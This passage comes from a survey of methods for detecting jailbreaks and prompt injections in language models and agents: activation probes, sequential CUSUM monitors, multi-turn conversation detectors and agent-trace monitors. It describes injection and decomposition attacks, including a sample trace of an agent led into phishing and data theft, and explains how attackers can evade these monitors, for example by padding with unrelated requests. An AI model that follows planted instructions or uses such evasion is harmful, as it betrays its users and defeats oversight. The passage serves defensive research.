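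Suppose there are only two activations, a and b, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The formula becomes d² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36.

| Input | Activations | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Q | (2, −2) | 2.8 | 6.3 |

Neither of Q's activations is remarkable by itself. Q stands out because they moved in opposite directions, which rarely happens with normal inputs.

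In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Lee, Lee and colleagues used this distance to detect altered pictures. They computed a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes, then scored a new picture by its distance to the nearest class mean. On small colour pictures, with a false-positive rate of 5%, the method caught 95.8% of the examples made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier measure. They tested the standard form of the attack, which does not try to keep the distance small.

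*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies the distance to language models and reports that it works well across different types of jailbreak. The inputs it treats as normal include plainly harmful requests as well as harmless ones. The detector is therefore designed to flag attempts to disguise a request, and other safeguards must handle harmful content, as with Jain and colleagues' perplexity filter.

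The covariance matrix of a language model's activations is hard to estimate. A layer with 4,096 activations, common in models with seven or eight billion parameters, has a matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries. A few thousand examples are too few to estimate that many values reliably, so detectors compress the activations into fewer dimensions or use estimation methods that are more stable with little data.

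### Linear probes

The Mahalanobis distance needs only normal examples, but it also flags harmless oddities. A developer who has examples of attacks as well can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each activation a weight and adds up the results:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. In the example above, a probe trained on attacks like Q might learn the weights (1, −1) and a constant of −2. It would then score P at 0.12 and Q at 0.88.

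The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model already computes. A probe on 4,096 activations takes 4,096 multiplications, while a model with eight billion parameters takes roughly eight billion to process one token. A separate guard model would have to process the whole text again.

### Before and after the e-mail

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, used such a probe to detect planted instructions. Their system, TaskTracker, looks for a change in the model's task after it reads outside data. For the office agent, the procedure would be:

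1. Give the model the employee's request for a summary, and ask it to list the requests it is going to carry out.
2. Record the activations at the last token, before the model writes anything.
3. Do the same with the request and the e-mail together.
4. Subtract the first set of activations from the second.
5. Let a linear probe classify the difference as clean or attacked.

Employees can ask for almost anything, so the activations vary greatly from one request to the next. Subtracting removes much of this variation and leaves mainly the effect of the e-mail. The method needs two more passes through the model than the probe alone, but the model doesn't have to generate any text.

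Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probes on encyclopaedia passages with harmless extra tasks inserted, such as trivia questions. The test set also contained jailbreaks and malicious requests, neither of which appeared in the training data. On all six open models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, a probe at a suitable layer reached an AUC of at least 0.99. Probes at the lowest layer reached only 0.62 to 0.83.

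The probe did worse on a private set of about 13,000 harder examples, which included long documents, several languages, encoded text and synthetic e-mails. Its AUC fell to 0.934, while a commercial classifier trained on data resembling this set scored 0.959. Retraining the probe on similar data raised its AUC to 0.989.

In the e-mail contest described earlier, TaskTracker caught most of the attacks, but its recall depended on which model supplied the activations. Even the lower of its two false-positive rates on the Enron e-mails, 4%, would mean about 40,000 false alarms per million harmless messages.

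TaskTracker does not show whether an attack will succeed. A second version measures the distance between the two sets of activations, and Abdelnabi and colleagues found similar distances whether or not the model carried out the planted task. But the distance depended on how the model treated the text. When they had a model summarise chat transcripts full of instructions, the average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean text. Firmly telling the model to ignore any instructions in the transcripts lowered the average to 0.54.

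### Present or successful

A detector that blocks every planted instruction also blocks the ones the model would have ignored. If the office agent would have summarised the supplier's e-mail and left the invoices alone, blocking the e-mail only means the employee doesn't get a summary. To avoid such needless blocking, *BASIS* predicts separately whether an injection is present and whether it will succeed.

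It reads the model's attention instead of its activations. A language model contains many attention heads, each of which distributes weights over the earlier tokens to determine how much each contributes to the next step. *BASIS* builds on Attention Tracker, a detector that looks for attention moving from the user's task to the injected text. For each head, it computes the share

ρ = attention to instructions / (attention to instructions + attention to data)

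If a head gives 30% of its attention to the operator's instructions, 10% to the e-mail and the rest to formatting marks, ρ is 0.75. If a planted command swaps the first two percentages, ρ falls to 0.25.

Two linear probes score each input from these shares just before the model starts to answer. The existence probe is trained on clean and attacked inputs, while the breach probe is trained only on attacked inputs, labeled by whether the model followed the injection in a trial run. The system blocks an input only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

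The benefit of using both probes depends on how many injections fail. In one experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B classified the sentiment of texts, and 322 of 500 attacks failed even with the simplest operator prompt. The existence probe alone would have blocked all 322. The two probes together blocked only about 40 of these failed attacks, but they let through 8 of the 178 successful ones. With the strongest operator prompt, all 500 attacks failed and the two probes together blocked none.

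Across six models and four tasks, the two probes blocked an average of 18.4% of the failed attacks and caught 93.2% of the successful ones. Most of this benefit seems to come from training on attack outcomes, since a single probe trained to predict success did almost as well, with 18.7% and 92.9%. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) also tests internal signals separately on successful and failed attacks to find out which of the two events each signal tracks.

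If the breach probe wrongly predicts that an attack will fail, the system lets the attack through even though the existence probe detected it. This happened often when the larger Qwen3-32B translated texts. Even with the strongest operator prompt, the system missed 50 of 190 successful attacks and still blocked 38% of the failed ones. Attackers can also optimise their attacks against the breach probe's scores. When *BASIS* did this with 50 attacks, the share of successful attacks that the system caught fell from 94% to 73%.

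The existence probe had a perfect AUC of 1.000 on every model and task, but the test was probably too easy. Apart from the optimised attacks, every injection ended with the same sentence, which began "Output nothing else." The probe may have learned to react to this sentence or to the similar demands before it. A probe trained on one type of attack also detected the other five perfectly, but all six shared the sentence, so this result does not rule out that explanation.

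### Following the answer as it develops

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence over time by monitoring activations while the model writes its answer. The researchers found that a jailbreak often looks harmless at the end of the prompt, because a story or a cipher hides the request. As the model writes out the forbidden instructions, its activations move towards those of openly harmful requests.

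TrajGuard describes two regions of activations, using 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions. For each new token of the answer, it computes

risk = distance to the harmless centre − distance to the malicious centre

Both are Mahalanobis distances, computed after compressing each layer's activations to 64 dimensions. The system smooths the risk over eight tokens and averages it over eight layers. It then updates a running score, which is 20% the new value and 80% the previous score, and raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row.

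Suppose the threshold is 5, and the averaged risk jumps from 0 to 10 and stays there. The running score rises to 2, 3.6, 4.9, 5.9, 6.7 and 7.4, so the alarm comes at the sixth token. If the risk returns to 0 after one token, the score never exceeds 2 and no alarm follows.

An alarm pauses the answer. A language model then reads the question and the partial answer and decides whether to stop the answer there. In the main tests, the protected model did this check itself, with a special prompt. If it judges the partial answer safe, the score returns to zero and the answer continues.

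Liu and colleagues tested twelve kinds of jailbreak on 100 harmful requests. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer. Qwen3Guard read only the prompts.

| Protected model | No defence | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

The reported "detection rate" of 95% is the share of attempts that did not succeed against TrajGuard. It is not recall, because about 35% of the attempts failed without a defence. TrajGuard reduced successful attacks by about 92% relative to the undefended models. Its advantage over Qwen3Guard is modest, and the comparison does not show whether TrajGuard would beat a guard that also reads the answer.

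Detection took 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks and about 86 for one that nests the request inside layers of fiction. If an operator shows the answer as the model writes it, the user would therefore see the beginning before the detector flags the attack.

Liu and colleagues measured false positives on Vicuna-7B. TrajGuard blocked none of 200 ordinary instructions, though with a sample this small the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. On 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, the model refused 37% without any defence. TrajGuard raised that rate by 1.5 percentage points, and Qwen3Guard raised it by 12.4.

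The low figure depends on the language model that checks the alarms. Without it, false positives on the two harmless sets together rose by 18.4 points instead of 1.0. The monitor triggered a check an average of 0.47 times per dangerous-sounding question, so activations near the harmful region are weak evidence of a harmful answer and are useful mainly for deciding when to run the slower check. TrajGuard would probably miss the office attack, because forwarding an invoice does not resemble the malicious instructions that define its harmful region.

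### Access, transfer and hidden shortcuts

All these methods require access to the model's internals. A company that runs an open model has this access, and so does a developer that runs its own model. Anthropic, for example, uses a probe on its own models in Constitutional Classifiers++. A customer who uses a commercial model over the internet usually receives only text.

A probe also works only with the model that supplied its training activations. Another model may have a different number of activations, and even if the number matches, the same position in the list can carry different information. Updating the model can cause the same problem. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not test whether probes transfer between fine-tuned versions, but they suggest running a stable second model just for detection. The probe would then measure how the second model responds to an e-mail, and the office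 agent might respond differently.

A probe, like a text classifier, may have learned the topic or style of its training examples instead of the attack, and this is the hardest limit to rule out. Karne's results suggest that Latent Guard, which also reads activations, depends on style, since it caught most of the blunt requests but missed most of the indirect ones that the model answered.

Abdelnabi and colleagues checked for both problems. To rule out a change of topic, they planted a question about the same passage the user had asked about, and the probe still reached an AUC of 0.999 on a small model. They then put the same questions into the clean passages as ordinary prose, such as "you may be wondering" followed by the question and its answer. Probes at two early layers dropped to 0.62 and 0.58, while those at later layers stayed at about 0.99. So the later layers distinguished a command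 from a mention of the same question, at least in these passages. But they say it is unclear whether the activations represent what the tasks mean or only structural features, such as where an instruction appears in the text.

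## How can an attack spread over several messages be recognised?

When an attack is spread over several messages, each message may give only a slight reason for suspicion. A monitor has to combine these reasons into one decision, preferably before the conversation ends. Statisticians worked on the same problem in the 1950s for factories, where inspectors had to tell from small changes in measurements that a machine had started to produce faulty parts. Several monitors for language models now use the rule those statisticians found.

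### Adding up weak evidence

The log-likelihood ratio expresses how strongly one message points to an attack:

lᵢ = log( p(xᵢ | attack) / p(xᵢ | harmless) )

Here xᵢ is the i-th message, and the two probabilities are how often such a message occurs in attacks and in harmless conversations. Suppose an outside sender repeatedly writes to the office agent and asks in one message where the company keeps its invoices. If such questions make up 3% of the messages in attacks of this kind but only 2% of harmless messages, the ratio is 1.5 and its natural logarithm is about 0.4. A message that is more common in harmless conversations has a ratio below 1 and a negative logarithm.

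Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the evidence from independent messages can be added. Five messages as suspicious as this one have a total of 2.0 and make the odds of an attack 7.6 times higher. But if one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, the odds after these five messages are still about 1,300 to 1 against. A total of 9.2, or about 23 such messages, would make an attack as likely as not.

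A plain running total has another weakness. Harmless messages push it below zero, so after a long innocent opening an attack has to make up the deficit before the total says anything. The CUSUM rule (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page published in 1954, prevents this by never letting the total fall below zero:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + lᵢ), starting from G₀ = 0, with an alarm when Gᵢ ≥ h

The table follows five messages with a threshold h of 2.

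| Message | Evidence lᵢ | Plain total | CUSUM score Gᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 (alarm) |

Each message contributes less than 1, but the fifth triggers the alarm. The plain total stays below 2 because it still includes the first two messages, which lower it.

Raising the threshold h reduces false alarms but delays detection. With true log-likelihood ratios, the delay grows roughly in proportion to h, while the average number of harmless messages before a false alarm is at least eʰ. That minimum is only about seven messages at h = 2 and about a million at h = 13.8. But if each attack message contributes 0.77, the average of the last three in the table, a threshold of 13.8 triggers the alarm only after about 18 attack messages. The test conversations described below average about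 five exchanges, so a monitor with so few false alarms would need much stronger evidence from each message.

Moustakides proved in 1986 that no other rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. For the rule to work, the accumulated evidence must on average rise during an attack and fall otherwise. True log-likelihood ratios always meet this condition if attacks and harmless messages differ at all. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that the defender knows how often each one occurs during attacks and otherwise. Conversations violate both assumptions, because each message depends on the ones before it and nobody knows the true frequencies. Designers therefore replace lᵢ with a score from a model and have to make sure themselves that the accumulated score falls on average in harmless conversations.

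*SafeDream* (2026) does not meet this condition. It converts a model's estimate r of the risk in each turn into log-odds, log(r / (1 − r)), and subtracts the average log-odds of harmless conversations. The average increment in a harmless conversation is then zero instead of negative, so the score drifts upwards by chance. If the increments have a standard deviation of 1, the average score is about 7 after 100 harmless steps and about 79 after 10,000, so a long enough harmless sequence will cross any fixed threshold. This drift hardly matters in a conversation of five turns, but it does when the steps are tokens. Subtracting slightly more than the average would solve the problem but make detection slower.

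### A change inside one prompt

Alshaalan and Rodrigues apply CUSUM to the tokens of a single prompt in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. They look for the point at which a harmful request ends and a machine-optimised string begins. At each token, the detector computes the entropy of the protected model's prediction for the next one:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

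Entropy measures how open the choice is. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39, while one token at 97% and three at 1% give 0.17. Perplexity, by contrast, depends on the token that actually followed. The detector works in four steps:

1. It computes the entropies over the operator's system prompt and records their median and typical spread.
2. For each token of the user's prompt, it subtracts this median from the entropy and divides by the spread.
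3. It adds up the results with the CUSUM rule and raises an alarm at the threshold.
4. It goes back to the last token at which the score was zero and marks the next one as the probable start of the string.

The test set contained 1,012 attack prompts from five search programs, most of which try to produce fluent text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues added 1,012 harmless prompts, chosen to match the fluent attacks in perplexity. Perplexity over the whole prompt therefore separated the two groups only about as well as chance, with an AUC between 0.46 and 0.51 on six open models. The CUSUM detector's AUC on the same models ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. On LLaMA-2-7B it reached 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the best windowed perplexity filter, but on Vicuna-7B the windowed filter did better, with 0.85 against 0.82.

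The improvement comes from the accumulation more than from the entropy. On LLaMA-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared both ingredients and found these AUCs:

| Quantity measured at each token | Highest single value | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| How surprising the token is, as in perplexity | 0.783 | 0.918 |
| Entropy | 0.706 | 0.878 |

Surprise worked better than entropy in both columns, but the remaining tests used entropy because it allows a baseline from the system prompt.

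The detector also located the inserted strings well. Of the prompts that set off an alarm on LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% were attacks in which the alarm came inside the inserted string. The rest were harmless prompts, and no alarm came before a string had begun. Since there were as many attacks as harmless prompts, these figures imply a recall of about 84% and a false-positive rate of about 22%, which would mean about 220,000 false alarms in the service with a million requests. The rate could be lower in practice, because half of the harmless prompts came from a multilingual set of questions, which made them harder for the detector than ordinary traffic.

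The main tests subtract only the median, so the score of a long ordinary prompt tends to grow by chance, as in SafeDream. Alshaalan and Rodrigues report even higher F1 scores when they add half a point at every token, which raises the score even when nothing has changed. They matched the two groups on perplexity, but if the attack prompts were longer, some of this improvement may reflect length.

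They do not claim the detector is optimal, because entropy is not a log-likelihood ratio and successive tokens depend on one another. The method needs access to token probabilities, and they tested it only on strings at the end of a user's prompt, so it is unknown how well it would detect an instruction planted in an e-mail. A CUSUM monitor also missed most of the attacks in an audit described in a later section.

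### When the intent becomes visible

Unlike an inserted string, an attack spread over several messages may never disturb the text at a definite point. How much of the conversation a defender has to see depends on how the attacker has arranged the harmful goal. In their survey *SoK*, Li and colleagues sorted 45 published multi-message jailbreak methods by this arrangement.

| How the attacker arranges the goal | What a defender has to see |
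|---|---|
| Escalation: harmless early turns make a later request look like a natural continuation | The whole conversation |
| Refinement: the goal stays the same while the attacker changes the approach | Often a single turn, but the whole conversation if an AI agent or a person plans the approach |
| Branching: the attacker explores several related conversations and uses what works | Several linked conversations |
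| Splitting: separate sessions each receive a part of the goal | Several linked sessions |

Refinement is often visible in a single turn because the attacker keeps asking for the same thing. In an escalation attack, the last request may be as short as "now write that up", and what "that" means is clear only from the earlier turns.

The table describes tendencies. Li and colleagues inferred the required view from the design of each attack and did not measure it with detectors. Two reviewers initially agreed on the classification of 40 of the 45 methods, then discussed the rest. Many methods belong in more than one row. For example, Crescendo, a well-known attack that starts from a harmless topic and escalates, appears under escalation, where the required view is the whole conversation, and under refinement, where it is a single turn.

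Li and colleagues also ran experiments on escalation and refinement attacks. Success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organised the messages than on the length of the conversation or the number of queries. Treating long conversations as suspicious therefore does little to help detect these attacks.

Decomposition attacks leave the least evidence in any single message. For the benchmark *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a language model split each of 253 harmful agent tasks into three to nine subtasks, six on average. No subtask was meant to contain both the capability and the specific details that make the task harmful. In the office, one request might set up a rule for forwarding messages and another might supply an address for a contact list. The researchers had three guard models check each subtask, without the other subtasks or the original task, to confirm that it looked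 harmless.

### Reading the accumulated history

The simplest remedy is to give the detector all the messages so far, and to repeat the check at every turn. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, measured how much this helps. They train an embedding model to move harmful and harmless texts apart, then group each kind into clusters and use the cluster centres as prototypes. A new text gets the score

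p = exp(−d_h / T) / ( exp(−d_h / T) + exp(−d_b / T) )

where d_h is the distance to the nearest harmful prototype, d_b the distance to the nearest harmless one, and T controls how sharply the score reacts. With distances of 0.2 and 0.4 and a T of 0.1, the score is 0.88.

The test set contained 896 conversations, 568 of them harmful. In the attacks, the user agreed on a word code with the model and spread the instructions over several turns. Some of the harmless conversations contained harmful words but had a harmless goal. Qiu and Li counted a conversation as flagged if the detector flagged it at any turn. For comparison, they tested the same requests written as single prompts.

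| What the detector reads | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The current message only | 6.3% | 51.2% |
| All of the user's messages so far | 4.2% | 22.0% |
| The complete request in one prompt | 9.9% | 11.0% |

Reading the earlier messages reduced both missed attacks and false alarms, which moving the detection threshold cannot do. False alarms fell more, perhaps because a fragment of coded text looks strange when read without the messages before it.

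The detector still flagged twice as many harmless cases when it checked every turn as when it checked each complete request once. Each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of turns and its errors are independent, it flags 18% of harmless ten-turn conversations. Qiu and Li had also set the threshold using complete prompts, and it did not suit partial ones. A second classifier that used the same embeddings had done well on complete prompts but flagged every conversation in this test, harmful or not. An operator who wants to check every turn therefore has to set the threshold using unfinished conversations.

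A language model can do the same job without special training. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, built such a monitor for decomposition attacks on question answering, image generation and agent tasks. After each request, a small language model with a carefully written prompt judges all the requests so far together. If they add up to a harmful goal, the monitor can stop the sequence before the attacker has the last piece. The paper reports a defence success rate of 93%, higher than a reasoning model's in the same role, and a 90% reduction in cost. The success rate does not measure how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work, such as the long series of related requests that a programmer or researcher often sends.

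An attacker can try to hide the pieces of an attack among unrelated requests, which is a serious problem for a rule that adds up evidence. If a harmless message with a value of −0.7 follows both the third and the fourth message in the CUSUM example, the score runs 0.6, 0, 0.8, 0.1 and 1.0, and the last message no longer triggers the alarm. The rule depends on the evidence rising on average, and here it no longer does. A model that reads the requests together can ignore the irrelevant ones, and Chen, Joshi and colleagues report that their monitor withstood such additions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* includes a harder test in which every second request is harmless and unrelated.

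The same benchmark counts an alarm as timely only if it comes after there is enough evidence of the harmful goal and before the harm is carried out. Rewarding the earliest alarm would favour a monitor that flags conversations at the first message, before they contain any evidence. In a decomposition attack, the time between these points may be short, because the same request can provide the evidence and obtain the piece the attacker still needs.

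### A detector trained on whole conversations

Rereading the whole conversation at each turn takes a lot of computation, because a standard language model compares every token with every other. For 24 turns of 256 tokens, this means 37.7 million comparisons in each layer. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs far fewer. A small language model first reads each turn separately and turns it into an embedding, which takes about 1.6 million comparisons per layer for all 24 turns. A second module then compares these embeddings to find patterns across the conversation, such as a return to a subject that the target model had refused to discuss. It can also look back at individual words in any turn.

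Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. They tested it on 14,038 others averaging 9.3 turns, counting user and model turns separately.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, reading up to four recent turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Average of the turn embeddings | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
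| Full two-level detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |

The method in the second row averages the same kind of turn embeddings that the full detector uses. Averaging ignores the order of the turns and dilutes a single revealing one. For example, if nine turns have a risk of 0.1 and one has a risk of 0.9, the average is 0.18. A harmless conversation on a delicate subject, with a risk of 0.2 in every turn, would have a higher average.

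Patterns across turns are not enough by themselves to recognise an attack. When Hu and colleagues removed access to individual words, recall stayed close to its previous level, at 90.8%, but the false-positive rate rose to 5.1%, which they attribute to harmless instructional conversations. A good lesson also begins with simple questions and becomes more specific, so its pattern can resemble escalation even though its content is harmless.

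The comparison with general models gives the trained detector an advantage, because its training and test data both include artificial conversations of the same types, such as gradual escalation and a single harmful turn inserted late. Hu and colleagues removed copies and shared openings or endings, but conversations from similar generators may still share a style that the detector learned in training and Claude did not. The detector also keeps only the 24 most recent turns, or about 12 exchanges, so it loses the opening of longer conversations.

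More importantly for a monitor, these results are for recorded conversations. The second module reads later turns when interpreting earlier ones, and it had the whole conversation except the model's final answer. In the training data, a conversation counts as a jailbreak only if the model gave harmful content at some point. The 92.1% recall therefore doesn't measure how many attacks the detector would have stopped in time. Even if it were used only to review finished conversations, in a million conversations with 100 attacks it would find about 92 of the attacks and wrongly flag about 28,000 harmless conversations.

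### Rules about the order of events

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly defines forbidden sequences of events, because a trained detector does not show a reviewer which messages led to an alarm, or why. It describes each exchange, consisting of a user's message and the model's reply, by 15 yes-or-no facts. Six concern the message, such as whether the user pursues a harmful objective or asks the model to continue. Seven concern the reply, such as whether it contains procedural detail or an effective refusal. Two carry over information from earlier exchanges. Fixed text patterns in English and Chinese determine these facts without a language model.

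Ten rules then define what counts as a violation. Four concern a single exchange, and six concern two consecutive ones. One of the six is

F( harmful objective ∧ X( request to continue ∧ substantive help ) )

In this notation, which comes from temporal logic, F means "at some point", X means "in the next exchange" and ∧ means "and". A simple program with three states can check the rule as the conversation proceeds:

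| Exchange | What happens | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary question and answer | Waiting |
| 2 | The user states a harmful objective, and the model refuses | Objective noted |
| 3 | The user asks the model to continue, and it gives detailed help | Alarm |

If the third exchange were about something else, the program would return to waiting, so an unrelated question could interrupt the rule, just as harmless messages lower a CUSUM score. SpecGuard uses its two history facts to connect exchanges separated in this way. One of them records that an earlier exchange established the objective the user now refers to.

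Every SpecGuard rule requires substantive help from the model, so a harmful request that the model refuses never causes an alarm. This avoids needless alarms. An alarm can still come before the user sees the reply, because in live use SpecGuard holds back each reply until it has checked the rules. SpecGuard also reports which rule, exchanges and words triggered the alarm. A check takes about 14 milliseconds per exchange on an ordinary computer processor.

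SpecGuard's developers tested it on 10,075 conversations from three datasets. The recall of the single-exchange rules can be calculated from the number of additional attacks that the other six rules found.

| Dataset | Recall, single-exchange rules | Recall, all ten rules | False-positive rate, all ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 97.1% | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 88.3% | 96.9% | 10.7% |
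| SafeMTData | 79.8% | 90.7% | 3.6% |

Adding the six rules about consecutive exchanges let SpecGuard find 381 more attacks with only 20 more false alarms, and detect more of the attacks by the midpoint of the conversation. Since the facts were the same with and without these rules, this is good evidence that the order of events carries information of its own. But the four other rules found most of the attacks. Many attacks in these datasets apparently contain at least one exchange in which a harmful objective and substantive help appear together, so a high score on such a dataset does not prove that a detector can follow an attack across turns.

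Four guard models caught between 6% and 63% of the attacks on the same data. They were given each exchange separately, as is standard for their interfaces, and might have done better with the conversation history. *SafeDream* reported a recall of 91.8% and a false-positive rate of 6.6% on SafeDialBench, while SpecGuard averaged 97.6% and 6.7% over the two languages. The two tests followed different procedures, so the six-point difference in recall is weak evidence that checking explicit rules works better than tracking accumulated risk.

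SpecGuard comes with a proof that its programs implement the rules exactly, but the proof starts from the 15 facts and does not cover the text patterns that produce them. If a pattern misses a harmful objective because the user worded it unusually, the rule is applied correctly to a wrong fact and does not detect the attack. Karne's tests showed how much recall trained guards lose when a request becomes indirect, and fixed patterns are likely to be at least as sensitive to wording. The developers froze the patterns and rules before the evaluation, but they used existing datasets, in which no attacker was trying to evade those patterns and rules.

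### Comparing two explanations

A log-likelihood ratio asks how well the same evidence fits two explanations. A language model can make a rough version of this comparison in words. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained the protected model itself to do so before each answer:

1. It looks through the conversation for 11 signs of manipulation, including appeals to authority, gradual escalation and the splitting of a task.
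2. It describes the user's intent once as harmless and once as adversarial, and rates the plausibility of each description from 1 to 10.
3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. The score determines whether it answers fully, answers with caution or refuses.

The second step is meant to stop the model from settling on one explanation too early. Increasingly specific questions about lethal doses fit a poisoner, but they also fit a nurse on a training course, so they should shift the balance less than they would if the model considered only the poisoner. The ratings are a language model's judgements, not probabilities, so the guarantees of the statistical rule don't apply to them.

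Miah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on conversations from five attack programs, on ordinary conversations, and on harmless ones about sensitive subjects. They then ran seven attack programs against it, two of which were not used in training. On average, 14.5% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 74.9% against the model without a defence and 31.4% with the best of six other defences. In tests of needless refusal, the model complied with 93.3% of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

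These figures measure how often attacks succeed against a defended model. The test counts an attack as failed whether the model recognised it or merely gave a cautious answer, so the success rate cannot be converted into a detector's recall. The test improves on recorded conversations because the attack programs generated new conversations with the defended model and could adapt to its replies. About one attack in seven succeeded, even though the model reviewed the whole conversation before every answer.

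## Do an agent's actions show that it has been steered?

An attacker can word an instruction in many ways, but the office agent does harm only if it forwards the invoices. A monitor that watches the agent's actions may therefore catch the attack however the e-mail is worded. It might also catch a user who splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi tested how well this works and how early the monitor raises an alarm. Other researchers train detectors on an agent's normal work and flag departures from it.

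### The harm window

A trace is the ordered record of the messages between the user, the agent and its tools, including tool calls and their results. Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by three choices:

- its view, the part of the trace that it reads;
- its cadence, the messages at which it gives a score;
- its scoring rule, which rates suspicion from 1 to 10.

The first alarm comes at the earliest message in the cadence whose score reaches the threshold. Most tests record only whether an alarm came, but a stolen document can't be recalled, so this benchmark also checks when. It marks three points in a harmful trace:

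- E, the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself;
- O, the message in which it commits to the attacker's final goal;
- X, the tool call that carries out this goal.

The harm window runs from E to X. An alarm before E counts as early and one after X as late.

In one trace of 72 messages, numbered from 0, a user leads the agent step by step towards stealing a company's financial data. At message 14, the agent drafts an e-mail to trick employees into revealing their passwords. At message 25, which is E, it commits to sending the e-mail. It then collects the passwords and logs in to the company's portal. At message 67, it announces that it will send the financial data to the attacker, and it does so at message 68. An alarm at message 14 is early, because an unsent draft does no harm. Alarms at 25 and 67 are timely, and an alarm at 71 is too late.

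This window is unusually wide. Its median length is 10 messages for decomposition attacks but only 2 for prompt injections, where the agent typically announces the planted task and carries it out in the next message. In the office, a monitor would have to raise the alarm after the agent writes "I will forward the invoices" and before it calls the mail program.

### The traces and the monitors

The benchmark contains 6,219 traces.

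| Kind of trace | Number | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition attack | 582 | The agent completes requests that add up to a harmful goal |
| Decomposition attack with distractions | 582 | The same, with unrelated harmless requests in between |
| Harmless task | 583 | The agent completes an ordinary task of several steps |
| Refused decomposition attack | 1,644 | The agent starts the same way but then refuses |
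| Obeyed injection | 1,881 | The agent carries out a planted instruction |
| Ignored injection | 947 | The agent reads the planted instruction but does only the user's task |

The user requests in the decomposition traces come from the dataset that Chen, Joshi and colleagues built for their sequential monitor. The injection traces begin with recorded runs from AgentDojo. The open model Gemma 4 26B-A4B wrote the rest, including the tool results, so no agent sent a real e-mail or opened a real account.

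Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 are prompts for a general language model and 3 use guard models. The simplest prompt shows the monitor only the agent's current message. Two others show it the whole history. One of these, the content-judging monitor, rates how malicious the user's tasks are when taken together, while the other, the action-judging monitor, rates only what the agent is doing now. In a fourth monitor, one model call quotes suspicious passages from the history, and a second call scores them without seeing the rest.

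### Judging the content or the action

The table shows the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. Recall and timing are measured at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. "In time" is the share of attacks in which the first alarm came within the harm window.

| Monitor | Decomposition: AUC | Recall | In time | Injection: AUC | Recall | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 | 82% | 62% |
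| Whole history, judging content | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 | none | none |
| Whole history, judging the current action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Selected quotations | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90% |

A monitor that judges the agent's actions detects decomposition attacks almost as well as one that judges content. On injections, it separates attacks from harmless traces almost perfectly, while the content monitor performs at about chance. The content monitor has no recall figure for injections because it gave 63% of the harmless traces the highest possible score, so any threshold that raises alarms would flag at least 63% of harmless traces.

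The pattern holds with models other than Gemma. On injections, the monitor that judges content had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.71 across nine models, while the monitor that judges actions had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.99 across ten. The 0.81 came from a model with only two billion parameters.

The AUC of 0.52 shows that the content of a trace doesn't reveal whether the agent obeyed a planted instruction, but it doesn't show that a monitor can't find injections by reading content. Every injection trace contains a planted instruction, including those that count as harmless because the agent ignored it, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction flags harmful and harmless traces alike. That would be correct for a filter meant to keep planted instructions away from the agent. *BASIS* draws the same distinction between present and successful injections. The guard models did better than the content-judging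 monitor, although, as Pramod and colleagues point out, none of the models' categories covers an agent acting on an instruction its user never gave.

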